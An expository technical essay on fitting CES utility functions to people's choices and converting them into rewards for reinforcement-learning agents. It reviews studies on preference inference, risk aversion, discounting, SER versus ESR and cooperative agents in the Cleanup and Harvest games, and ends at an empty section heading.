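The number of answers needed to estimate ρ depends on which baskets the designer offers. Suppose the designer wants to know whether ρ is −1 or 0.5, and the resident follows the logit choice rule with utility differences multiplied by 10, so that they choose a basket with a utility advantage of 0.25 92% of the time. The designer could repeatedly offer (1.1, 0.9) against a balanced basket worth 0.994, which is halfway between the utilities of (1.1, 0.9) under the two values of ρ. The resident would choose (1.1, 0.9) 49.1% of the time if ρ is −1 and 50.9% of the time if it is 0.5, so the designer would need about 12,000 answers to tell the two apart with 98% reliability. If the designer offered (2, 0) against (0.25, 0.25) instead,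 the majority of three answers would be that reliable.

Records of everyday life contain mostly the first kind of choice, because people avoid baskets that they think are terrible. A model can therefore predict every purchase in the record almost perfectly even if its ρ is badly wrong, which is the specification problem again. Asking people directly about extreme baskets is much better, although their answers will often be hypothetical, and they may be bad at imagining a winter week without heating. If CES is the wrong form, the ρ that fits near balance may also differ from the ρ that fits at the extremes. I would then not trust either value in the other region, however much data it was fitted to.

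### Does CES fit people's choices?

So far the formula has been an assumption. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared it with 525 alternatives, using choices about money for oneself and another person. In their main experiment, 73 students played in groups of four to eight. In each game, one student chose between two options while a partner predicted the choice. Each option gave the chooser and the partner between 1 and 5 points apiece. The four payoffs were random, so there were 5⁴ = 625 possible games. Students had eight seconds for each decision, swapped roles and met the same partners repeatedly. Each gave about 120 responses.

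Stanley and colleagues built their 526 functions by switching 17 features on or off, such as a dislike of inequality, separate terms for being ahead and behind, or an exponent on payoffs. They fitted each function to each student and ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion, which favours functions that fit well with few parameters. CES ranked 255th, ahead of the five other well-known functions they tested, including Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-aversion model, which ranked 292nd. On a scale where random guessing is 0% and giving every student their own best function is 100%, CES scored 41% and the top-ranked function 95%.

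The winning function has seven parameters: three exponents and separate weights for one's own payoff, the partner's payoff, being behind and being ahead. CES has one exponent for both payoffs, and its two weights must sum to 1. Both restrictions made the fit worse on average across the comparisons. CES also can't represent spite, and about a third of the choosers had a negative weight on the partner's payoff in the winning function.

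However, Stanley and colleagues limited the CES exponents to between 0.02 and 2, which ruled out negative values of ρ, as in Guo and colleagues' benchmark. CES therefore could not closely fit the choices of students who mainly wanted to protect whoever had less. The ranking also combines students' choices with their predictions of other people's choices, so it isn't purely a test of preferences. It probably shows that two parameters are too few to describe how people treat each other, but it is weaker evidence about food and heating, because people don't feel guilty when one good is ahead of the other.

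As with ρ in the balanced baskets, the exponents, which set the curvature, were generally harder to estimate than the weights, even when the fitted function was the true one. Stanley and colleagues used the winning function to simulate 73 choosers with known parameters, gave each 60 random games, and fitted the same function to their choices. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.83 for the weight on one's own payoff and 0.86 for the weight on the other player's, but only 0.39, 0.67 and 0.37 for the three exponents.

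Stanley and colleagues' main finding about selfishness is that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This is the average ratio for 30 of the 73 choosers, after the researchers excluded those with negative weights. Among the same 30, one's own payoff received 76% of the combined weight on average, which would be a ratio of about three, so a few people with tiny weights on the partner must be pulling the average ratio up. The ratio also isn't an exchange rate, because the two payoffs have different exponents. At the average exponents, 0.83 for oneself and 1.34 for the partner, a ratio of nine for a difference of one point becomes about 4.4 for a difference of four points. The winning function also has a separate term for guilt about being ahead, which makes people more generous than the ratio suggests. A designer who converted the ratio into a weight of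 0.9 in a CES function would therefore be modeling different preferences from the ones the study measured.

### Does the noise parameter absorb the outer exponent?

Stanley and colleagues left out the last step of the CES formula, raising the sum to the power 1/ρ. They argue that this step only rescales utility, so the noise parameter in the choice rule absorbs it and the predictions don't change. But the noise parameter can only absorb multiplication by a constant, because it divides every utility difference by the same number. Raising the sum to a power stretches some differences more than others.

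One choice from their range of payoffs is between two points each and one point each, and another is between five points each and four points each. With ρ = 0.5 and equal weights, full CES utility gives a difference of 1 in both cases, so a chooser with a noise parameter of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time in both. Without the outer exponent, the differences are √2 − 1 = 0.41 and √5 − √4 = 0.24. A noise parameter of 0.41 brings the first choice back to 73% but puts the second at 64%, so no single value reproduces both probabilities.

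The remark is therefore right about which option the chooser prefers for any positive ρ, but wrong about how often they choose it unless ρ = 1, where the outer exponent has no effect. The function that ranked 255th was the sum of isoelastic utilities from the previous section, without the division by ρ. Full CES might have ranked higher or lower.

In the previous section, choices between sure baskets couldn't distinguish these two functions. The frequencies 73% and 64% can, but only if the logit rule is right and people make more mistakes when the difference in utility is small. If people instead make more mistakes when the numbers are large, either function could produce the same frequencies.

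### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a much more general version of this problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour, so an observer who sees only behaviour can't work out what the person wants, even from a complete record of what they would do in every situation.

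Suppose the resident picks basket A over basket B 73% of the time. Under the logit rule, three different explanations could produce this rate. A may be better by 1, and the resident usually notices, with a sensitivity of 1. B may be better by 1, and the resident tends to pick the worse option, with a sensitivity of −1. Or the baskets may be equally good, and the resident has a habit of picking A.

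Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't find the right explanation of a person's choices by picking the simplest one, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Another is that they are perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite, and a third is that they want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Each takes hardly more information to write down than the behaviour itself. A realistic account, with ordinary human wants and biases, is likely to be longer.

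The designer therefore has to bring in assumptions from outside the choice data. Some are easy to accept, such as that the resident isn't trying to be cold. It is harder to know what to assume in less extreme cases. Suppose the resident buys little heating. They may not mind the cold, or they may forget about the heating until the flat is freezing. A CES fit will give heating a low weight in both cases, so an agent that maximises the fitted utility will keep the flat cold even if the resident is only forgetful. Asking the resident in January whether they are warm enough would help, but relying on the answer assumes that it is more trustworthy than the purchases.

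### Fitting preferences and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, make such assumptions explicit. They had three language models play games with a scripted partner, in which the players contributed to a common good, tried to prevent a shared loss or drew on a limited resource. Their utility function is a weighted sum of terms for the players' earnings, the gap between those earnings and the effect on the environment, rather than a CES function. Along with the weights, they estimated five parameters for how the model decides: how reliably it picks better actions, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action and how often it acts at random.

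A low contribution could come from indifference to the partner or from poor planning, so Abels and colleagues estimated all the parameters together and kept track of which combinations explained the choices about equally well. They repeated 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times, which helps separate noise from preference. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains, but the assumptions that limit it are explicit. The reliability parameter can't be negative, which excludes anti-rational explanations, and the priors favour explanations with few errors. According to Abels and colleagues, the joint model predicted new choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning.

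Language models also allow a check that is hard to do with people, because a researcher can tell them what to value. Abels and colleagues wrote 23 personas with known target weights. The correlation between target and estimated weights ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and was 0.83 in a set of 15 preference tests, ten adapted from established tests and five designed for the study. These results are encouraging, but a mismatch could mean either that the estimate was wrong or that the model didn't follow its instructions.

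Without a persona, all three models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own in the tests, but gave them almost no weight in the games. Abels and colleagues used the parameters from the tests to predict the last round of each game, where planning ahead no longer matters. In every case, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. A designer who fits a utility function to questionnaire answers should probably not expect it to hold when the same respondent is competing for something, at least if the respondent is a language model.

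The estimates also differed between games. For a persona that cared only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.98 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.88 in the one about a common good, but only 0.42 in the one about a limited resource. In that last game, taking less protects the resource and often earns the player more, because heavy use lowers everyone's returns. Greed and environmental concern can therefore lead to the same action, and when they do, the choice doesn't reveal which one motivated it.

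## How does a fitted utility become a reward an agent can maximise?

A designer who has correctly estimated the resident's weights and ρ still has to turn them into a reward. Purchases show only how the resident ranks one certain basket against another, but the agent has to choose between uncertain outcomes and add up results over many weeks. The designer must therefore decide how the reward treats risk and how it combines results across weeks, and each decision can change what the agent does.

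### Attitudes to risk

Suppose the agent can sign the resident up for one of two annual plans. The first supplies 30 units each of food and heating. The second supplies either 4 units of each or 100 units of each, with equal probability. When a basket has equal quantities of both goods, its CES utility U equals that quantity, so the first plan scores 30 and the second scores 52 on average. An agent that maximises expected U will therefore choose the second plan, despite the risk.

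The designer could also use ln U, which fits the same purchases equally well. The average of ln 4 and ln 100 is ln 20, so the risky plan is now worth as much as a sure 20 units of each good, its *certainty equivalent*. Since 20 is less than 30, the agent chooses the safe plan.

We can't tell which plan someone would want from how readily they substitute heating for food. In *Risk aversion with many commodities*, Kihlstrom and Mirman (1974) separated willingness to substitute from risk aversion by writing utility as φ(U), where U ranks the baskets and φ is an increasing function. A more concave φ makes a person more averse to risk but doesn't change their trade-offs between goods they are certain to get, as Mirman and Santugini (2013) explain in *Changing Income in an Uncertain Environment*.

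With CES, a convenient choice is φ(U) = U^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln U when r is 1, where r measures risk aversion.

| r | Certainty equivalent of the risky plan | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | risky |
| 0.5 | 36 | risky |
| 1 | 20 | safe |
| 2 | 7.7 | safe |

The sum of isoelastic utilities is the special case in which r = 1 − ρ. An agent that maximises this sum therefore takes the risky plan for a resident with ρ = 0.5 and the safe plan for a resident with ρ = 0.

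To estimate r, the designer has to ask about gambles, but not every gamble is informative. Karni (1981), in *On the Correspondence Between Multivariate Risk Aversion and Risk Aversion*, restates Kihlstrom and Mirman's condition that we can compare two people's attitudes to risk only if they rank sure baskets identically. Suppose the designer offers basket A for certain or a coin toss between A and B. Anyone who prefers B to A will take the toss, however much they dislike risk. Questions about balanced baskets avoid this problem because everybody prefers 100 units of each good to 30, and 30 to 4. If the resident chooses the safe plan of 30 over the gamble between 100 and 4, r must be above about 0.67, and varying the safe amount would narrow the range. If the answers fit no value of r, the designer could turn to another fitted form, such as the prospect-theory objective that Ramasubramanian,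 Niu and colleagues (2021) used to train agents in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*.

### Scoring each week or the total

Suppose a resident with ρ = −1 and equal weights could have either of two fortnights. The one-sided fortnight gives them (1, 0) in the first week and (0, 1) in the second, and the balanced fortnight gives them (0.4, 0.4) in both. If the designer scores each week and adds the scores, the one-sided fortnight is worth 0 and the balanced one 0.8. If the designer adds up the goods and scores the totals, the one-sided fortnight is worth 1, because its goods add up to (1, 1), and the balanced one is still worth 0.8.

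The right method depends on whether the goods can be stored. A warm week doesn't make up for an earlier freezing one, so weekly scoring suits heating. But the resident can store deliveries of tinned food and firewood, so for those the totals matter more.

Scoring each step also makes the result depend on the step's length. Suppose five units of food arrive every Monday and five units of fuel every Thursday. With weekly steps, each week scores 5. With half-weekly steps, the baskets are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the same deliveries score nothing. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, met this problem when the "goods" were the rewards of several agents. These rewards arrived at different times, so a CES function of the current step's rewards would have indicated inequality even where every agent ended up with the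 same amount. Wei and colleagues applied the function to discounted future returns instead, and scored gains and losses separately because the formula fails for negative quantities.

Weekly scoring also causes a problem if the designer uses V, the sum of isoelastic utilities, with a negative ρ, because V is then negative for every basket. At ρ = −1, a comfortable week with five units of each good scores −0.2. An agent that could cancel the service and receive zero reward afterwards would cancel at once, because continuing would give a negative total. Adding a constant to a utility function never changes a choice between two gambles, but adding one to a weekly reward changes how long the agent keeps the service running. The designer can fix this by subtracting from each week's reward the utility of whatever the resident would have after the service ended.

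In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) simulated a case where both daily and monthly exposure matter. Three workers share three tasks that involve a toxic substance. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus some noise. The most skilled worker gets 17.5 units a day from the most toxic task, and the least skilled would get 56. The utility functions put the danger threshold at about 25 units for a day and 400 for a month. When they scored each day separately, the agent learned to leave workers on the tasks that matched their skills. Without the noise, this schedule keeps the most skilled worker below the daily threshold but exposes them to 525 units over 30 days, which is above the monthly threshold.

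### Averaging outcomes or averaging utilities

If the designer scores totals that are uncertain, they also have to decide whether to average the baskets before applying the utility function or average the utilities afterwards. Suppose a coin toss gives the resident either (1, 0) or (0, 1), again with ρ = −1. The average basket, (0.5, 0.5), has a utility of 0.5, but both possible baskets have a utility of 0, so the average utility is 0.

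Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once, distinguishes two ways to apply a utility function u to the list of reward totals G. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) means maximising u(E[G]), the utility of the average outcome. *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) means maximising E[u(G)], the average utility of the outcomes. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), SER is more common in multi-objective reinforcement learning and ESR is more common in game theory. The two criteria agree when u is a weighted sum, as CES is at ρ = 1.

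With other utility functions, SER and ESR can favour different policies. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that uses the sum of the logarithms of two totals, which ranks baskets as CES does at ρ = 0. Its figures correspond to a choice between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Under SER, the best policy is to toss a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9), because the average is (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4). Under ESR, the best choice is (4, 4), because the coin toss is only as good as getting (3, 3) for certain.

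*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends SER when the user benefits from many runs of a policy and ESR when the user benefits from a single run. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that edits thousands of videos a day and cares about its average power use and average delay. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that a patient goes through an illness once and so should want ESR. Repetition alone doesn't seem enough to justify SER, though. An agent that served 1,000 flats and gave half only food and half only heating would deliver an excellent average basket but leave every resident unhappy. SER makes sense when somebody can pool the outcomes, as the company can with its electricity bill.

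It is less clear which order people follow. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) describes work by Ke and Zhang on whether a person combines the goods before judging the risk, or judges the risk to each good separately and then combines the results. A resident who judged each good separately and didn't mind risk would value the coin toss at 0.5, as SER does. Selden, and later Epstein and Zin, modelled saving similarly, replacing the uncertain future amount with its certainty equivalent before combining it with today's consumption. Mirman and Santugini object that this approach doesn't isolate risk aversion and can give results that conflict with how the person ranks sure outcomes.

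Mertens and colleagues also trained agents on the workers' monthly totals. Under ESR, the agent rotated the workers and kept all three near the threshold of 400. Under SER, it protected the two more skilled workers and gave the least skilled one the most toxic work. The order of averaging probably doesn't explain this difference. The monthly utility function gives a worker at the threshold a score of 0.5 and adds up the workers' scores, so the rotation scores about 1.5. Giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task every day lowers that worker's score to almost zero but lets the other two score close to 1 each, for a total of about 1.9 even under ESR. The ESR agent therefore seems to have missed the best policy. This may be due to the training algorithm, since Mertens and colleagues used a different one for each criterion.

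The agent sacrifices one worker because the reward adds the workers' scores, which treats the workers as perfect substitutes. Mertens and colleagues also tried multiplying the daily, monthly and long-run utilities together, so that the agent couldn't neglect any timescale. This agent assigned the least skilled worker to the most toxic task even more often, because each of the three utilities was still a sum over workers.

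### Running totals

An agent that maximises the utility of totals has to know those totals. Vamplew and Foale (2026) show this with a two-step example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The agent first receives four units of one of two goods, (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability. It then chooses four units of either good. Utility is the smaller of the two totals, which is the limit of CES for perfect complements. An agent that remembers the first step always picks the other good and scores 4. The state at the second step is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the state picks the wrong good half the time and scores 2 on average.

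The usual training methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the reward now and the value of future rewards. They break when utility is a CES function of totals, because the value of another unit of heating then depends on how much food and heating the resident has already had.

The solution is to add the running totals to the state. Kim and colleagues add the totals X and the time step t, and then pay the agent the change in utility at each step:

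reward at step t = u(X + x) − u(X)

where x is the basket the agent obtains in that step. When we add up these rewards, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel and leave the utility of the final totals minus that of the starting totals. In the one-sided fortnight, the agent gets 0 in the first week and 1 in the second. In the balanced fortnight, it gets 0.4 each week. The sums are 1 and 0.8, as they should be. An earlier method paid the whole utility at the end, but paying the changes gives the agent feedback along the way.

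The enlarged problem is harder to solve because the totals can take any value. Even a problem with a handful of states now has infinitely many, so the agent has to generalise between them.

Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent also needs the totals after training, when an ordinary agent no longer needs rewards. Supplying them is easy in a video game but can be difficult for a robot whose designers measured its rewards with special cameras in the laboratory. For the household assistant, somebody has to keep reading the meter and recording the groceries. The resident doesn't have to report any utilities, because the program can compute them from the quantities.

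If nobody can measure the quantities after training, the agent could use a model's predictions instead, but it should then also train with them. Vamplew and Foale extend their example with a safe option that gives (3, 3) in total. An agent that receives its actual totals should ignore this option, since it can always score 4. If predictions replace the totals after training, the agent's input after the first step is (2, 2), the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4). This input doesn't show which good is missing, so the agent's average score falls to 2. An agent trained with the predictions would have chosen the safe option and scored 3.

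### Discounting

The rewards for changes in utility add up correctly only if the agent doesn't discount them. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms do discount, often by default. With a discount factor of 0.6, the one-sided fortnight has a return of 0.6, because its gain of 1 comes in the second week. The balanced fortnight has a return of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the agent now prefers it. The preference reverses at any discount factor below two thirds.

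To see why, write U₁ to U_T for the utility of the running totals after each of T steps, and let the starting utility be zero. With discount factor γ, the return is

γ^(T−1) U_T + (1 − γ)(U₁ + γU₂ + … + γ^(T−2) U_(T−1))

The agent therefore also earns reward for having high totals early, which isn't part of the utility function. This effect is small when the discount factor is close to 1 and the task is short. Over a year of daily steps with a discount factor of 0.99, however, the final utility has a weight of only about 0.026.

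If the algorithm requires discounting, the designer can instead give the agent a reward of γu(X + x) − u(X) at each step. The terms cancel again, leaving a return of γ^T U_T minus the starting utility. This reward preserves the ranking of policies as long as every episode has the same length. If the agent can choose when to stop, it will still tend to stop too early.

If the resident also cares less about goods that arrive later, the designer should discount the goods before computing utility. With a discount factor of 0.6, the one-sided fortnight has discounted totals of (1, 0.6) and a utility of 0.75, and the balanced fortnight has (0.64, 0.64) and a utility of 0.64.

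| How the designer scores the fortnight | One-sided weeks | Balanced weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of each week, added up | 0 | 0.8 |
| Changes in utility of the totals, undiscounted | 1 | 0.8 |
| The same changes, discounted by 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Corrected changes, γu(X + x) − u(X), discounted by 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Goods discounted by 0.6, changes undiscounted | 0.75 | 0.64 |

### Baskets with a missing good

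Agents try many bad actions early in training, so they will often produce baskets that contain none of some good. The CES formula causes problems for these baskets whenever ρ is below 1. For ρ from 0 up to 1, the marginal utility of a good grows without limit as its quantity approaches zero, so a tiny change in the basket can produce a huge update to the policy. For negative ρ, U itself is easier to handle, as long as the program uses the limiting value of 0 instead of the formula. If ρ is zero or negative, V is minus infinity for these baskets.

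Running totals start at zero, so the problem arises at the first step. Kim and colleagues set the reward at that step to u(x) instead of u(x) − u(0), which avoids subtracting minus infinity when u is a logarithm. This isn't enough if the first basket is (1, 0), because its logarithmic utility is also minus infinity, so the next change in utility is infinite or undefined.

A common fix for such formulas is to add a small amount, called a *floor*, to every quantity. This can change the preferences considerably. The table gives the scores of a basket with ten units of food and no heating when both goods have equal weights.

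| Utility function | No floor | Floor of 0.0001 | Floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, ρ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.52 | 2.66 |
| U, ρ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| U, ρ = 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| U, ρ = −1 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| V, ρ = −1 | minus infinity | −5,000 | −50 |

At ρ = 0.1, counting a hundredth of a unit of heating that the resident doesn't have makes the basket almost 60 times as good. With V and ρ = −1, the floor sets the penalty for leaving the resident without heating. If the floor is 0.0001, a one in 10,000 chance of no heating lowers expected utility by about 0.5, the same as dropping from two units of each good a week to one. The agent may then spend a large part of the budget on preventing very unlikely failures. The designer should therefore choose the floor like any other parameter, by judging how bad a week without heating is.

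Values of ρ very close to zero cause a different error. If ρ is 10⁻¹⁷, an ordinary computer rounds every x^ρ to 1, so every basket that contains some of each good gets a utility of 1. The program should switch to the Cobb–Douglas formula before ρ gets that small.

### What a reward without memory can express

A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action. Scoring each week with U gives a Markov reward if the state and action determine the basket. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) investigate what else a single Markov reward can express if the designer adds nothing to the state. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to have the right optimal policy. This is strict, but training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones.

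Their first theorem concerns objectives that depend on the expected returns of several rewards, as SER does. A single Markov reward can reproduce such an objective's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. A single Markov reward therefore generally cannot reproduce the ranking given by CES with ρ below 1. An exception is perfect complements when one good is always scarcer, because only that good then affects utility.

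Their other theorem is about risk. If two Markov rewards order all conceivable histories in the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. So a designer who wants the agent to maximise the expected logarithm of its return, or an isoelastic function of it, can't do so by changing the reward for each step. Intuitively, a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past, while a risk-averse person's willingness to gamble may depend on what they have already gained.

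The theorem's restriction may not apply in a particular environment, because some histories may be impossible there. If only one history leads to each state, the state already records the past, and the designer can express any function of the return as a reward. Skalse and Abate consider this impractical, since the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to other environments. Adding running totals to the state uses the same idea but needs only the information that matters for utility.

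Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that serves several people or objectives. He starts from a theorem by Harsanyi. If each person and the agent satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for choices among gambles, and the agent is indifferent between two options whenever all the people are, then the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Pitis notes that combining the utilities with a non-linear power function is incompatible with this result.

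SER and ESR each run into a problem if the quantities in the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two people's payoffs, both people are risk-neutral, and ρ is −1. Under SER, both outcomes are worth 0 but the toss between them is worth 0.5, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. ESR satisfies those conditions, but under it the toss is worth 0 and a sure (0.5, 0.5) is worth 0.5, even though both people are indifferent between the two. A designer who wants an agent to favour equality therefore has to give up either the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions or the principle that two options are equally good when everyone affected is indifferent between them. This conflict doesn't arise when the quantities are food and heating, which have no preferences of their own to respect, so ESR is the natural choice there.

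Even weighted sums can produce inconsistent plans when the objectives have different discount factors. In Pitis's example, an agent can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever has a value of 3.00, and playing today and then working forever has a value of 3.20, which is the best available. The agent therefore plays today, but it faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever, which has a value of only 1.00. Pitis proves that, in general, no Markov reward can combine objectives with different discount factors while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions and keeping today's plans consistent with tomorrow's choices.

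The solution again requires memory, but only one extra number per objective. After each day, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for another day and then working forever is worth 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working.

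This makes the agent stick to the plan that was best on the first day, a drawback if the person's preferences change. The resident who wants more heating in January than in June would still get June's plan in January. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade. He tests this on a person who gradually comes to value occasional play. When the old weights count for 90% at each update and the current preferences for 10%, the agent plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.2.

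## What happened when agents were trained on such rewards?

In a paper written for a 2022 conference and posted online in July 2026, Wei and colleagues rewarded pairs of game-playing agents with a CES function of both agents' scores. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, applied an isoelastic curve to one of a language model's rewards. Both groups got better behaviour than from a plain sum or average of the rewards. Both chose their parameters by trying a range of values and keeping the ones that worked best, not by fitting them to anybody's choices.

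### Two games about apples

Wei and colleagues took both of their games from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). The agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, see only the squares near them, and earn a point for each apple they collect.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow in an orchard only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste builds up in the river, and each episode starts with too much of it for any apples to grow. An agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river, which earns no reward, while the others can stay and eat.

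In *Harvest*, nobody has to clean, but apples regrow only near other apples. The chance of regrowth at each step is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 0.5% with one, and zero with none, so a patch never recovers if the agents strip it completely. In both games, an agent can also fine another agent 50 points, losing one point itself.

### The rewards that competed

Wei and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm, which makes an action more likely if the return that follows it is higher than expected. They replaced each agent's return with the CES function that Andreoni and Miller used to model giving, with weight a on the agent's own return and 1 − a on its partner's. Only future returns count, so an agent that took most of the apples early in an episode has no reason to let its partner catch up later.

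They compared these agents with three other kinds. The selfish agents received only their own points, and the average-reward agents received the average of both agents' points. These are the selfish and utilitarian cases of the CES formula (a = 1, and a = 0.5 with ρ = 1). The inequity-averse agents came from Hughes and colleagues, who had adapted Fehr and Schmidt's model of people who dislike unequal payoffs. For two agents, the reward is

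own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

where "own" and "other" are the two agents' payoffs, α measures envy and β measures guilt. Since two agents rarely pick apples at the same moment, the penalties compare smoothed totals of recent rewards.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and found that guilt and envy helped in different games. Guilty agents cooperated in Cleanup, where two of the five did a lot of cleaning, but envy didn't help there. In Harvest, a single envious agent could stop the others from overpicking by fining them, although the fines used up a large part of the gain. The best values in their search were α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. An agent with both values would be very envious and feel almost no guilt, which is the wrong combination for Cleanup. It would rate 10 points for itself and none for its partner at 9.5, but 5 points each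 at only 5. Wei and colleagues don't give α and β when they describe their baseline, so it's hard to say how likely it was to succeed.

### Cleanup

Wei and colleagues made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning action fail half the time. Based on their search, they chose a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. They then trained each kind of agent in ten runs of 50,000 episodes, each run with a different random seed. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it averaged at least 50 uses of the cleaning action per episode.

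| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Points per episode, both agents | Equality of points | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES | 9 of 10 | 310 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Average of both | 0 of 10 | 180 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Own points only | 0 of 10 | 120 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 140 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Each equality score is one minus the ratio of the gap between the two agents to their total, so 1 means equal shares and 0 means one agent has everything. With the average reward, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. The CES agents split both the points and the cleaning roughly 60 to 40. In the ordinary version of the game, where cleaning always works, both CES agents cleaned in six of ten runs, while both inequity-averse agents cleaned in three.

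Discounting aside, the average-reward agents were rewarded for the total number of points, which the third column measures. The CES agents were trained on a different reward and still got 72% more points, so the average-reward agents can't have been doing what was best by their own reward. They had settled into a division of labour, and training never moved them away from it. They cleaned nearly as often as the CES agents (about 280 times per episode against 300) but got far fewer apples.

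The CES reward helped here as a training aid, because it led the agents to a policy that was better even for someone who cares only about the total and not about fairness. We can't tell from this whether CES describes anyone's preferences.

### Harvest

For Harvest, another search led to a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6. The CES agents earned about 720 points per episode, compared with 580 for the average-reward agents, 490 for the selfish ones and 430 for the inequity-averse ones. Points were spread fairly equally among agents under every reward, with equality scores between 0.88 and 0.99.

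The other agents improved quickly at first and then got worse. By the end of training they were stripping the map, leaving hardly any apples when an episode finished. The CES agents learned more slowly and ended at about the level where the others had peaked, so a designer who stopped training the others at their peak would have done about as well. Wei and colleagues also used only one random seed for this comparison, so I would put much less weight on it than on the ten runs of Cleanup.

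### Changing one parameter at a time

The CES agents differ from the average-reward agents in both a and ρ, so the main comparison can't show which mattered. Wei and colleagues therefore varied them separately in Cleanup, again with ten runs per setting.

The experiments held ρ at 0.6 and lowered a, the weight each agent puts on its own returns, from 0.9 to 0.1. As a fell, the agents cleaned more and shared the cleaning more evenly, but both kinds of equality collapsed when a became very small. This may be because, under the demand rule, an agent with a = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6 would keep only about 0.4% of a fixed number of apples, so it loses almost no utility if its partner takes everything.

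In Cleanup, lowering the curvature parameter ρ from 1 to −0.2, with the weight a fixed at 0.3, hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but led the agents to share the points and the cleaning more equally. How much the agents did for each other depended instead on the weight.

In Harvest, lowering *a* prevented the late drop in performance. Changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference in groups of five, and even ρ = −10 only reduced the drop. We should expect this in Harvest, where the agents' shares are already nearly equal, because ρ matters only when a basket is unbalanced.

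### What was human about the reward?

The formula came from behavioural economics, and Wei and colleagues cite Andreoni and Miller's experiment as one of their sources for it. Their parameter values differ greatly from those Andreoni and Miller found. An agent with a = 0.3 values an apple for its partner more than twice as highly as one for itself when their returns are equal, while people generally weight themselves far more heavily than a stranger. An agent with a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 would give its partner 74% of a fixed number of apples. Hughes and colleagues report that in experiments, most people given money they can share with a stranger offer between 10% and 50% of it.

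Wei and colleagues didn't test the functions fitted to Andreoni and Miller's students, but their results for different values of a suggest that agents with the students' higher weights on themselves would clean less and leave more of the work to one partner. That's no reason to think the fitted values are wrong. A designer who wants two robots to cooperate can use whatever reward produces cooperation, but one who wants a robot to act on a resident's preferences needs a reward that matches those preferences. For the second designer, the experiment shows only that an agent can learn from a CES reward.

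The paper also misdescribes ρ. It says that agents with ρ = 0 don't consider inequality, but in the formula this is true of ρ = 1. The error makes a large difference at ρ = 0.2, the value chosen for Cleanup. With equal weights, ten apples for one agent and none for the other score 0.31, while five each score 5. A reader relying on the text would think an agent with ρ = 0.2 was almost indifferent between the two. The experiments treat ρ = 1 as the least fair setting, so the error doesn't affect the results.

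### When the returns are negative

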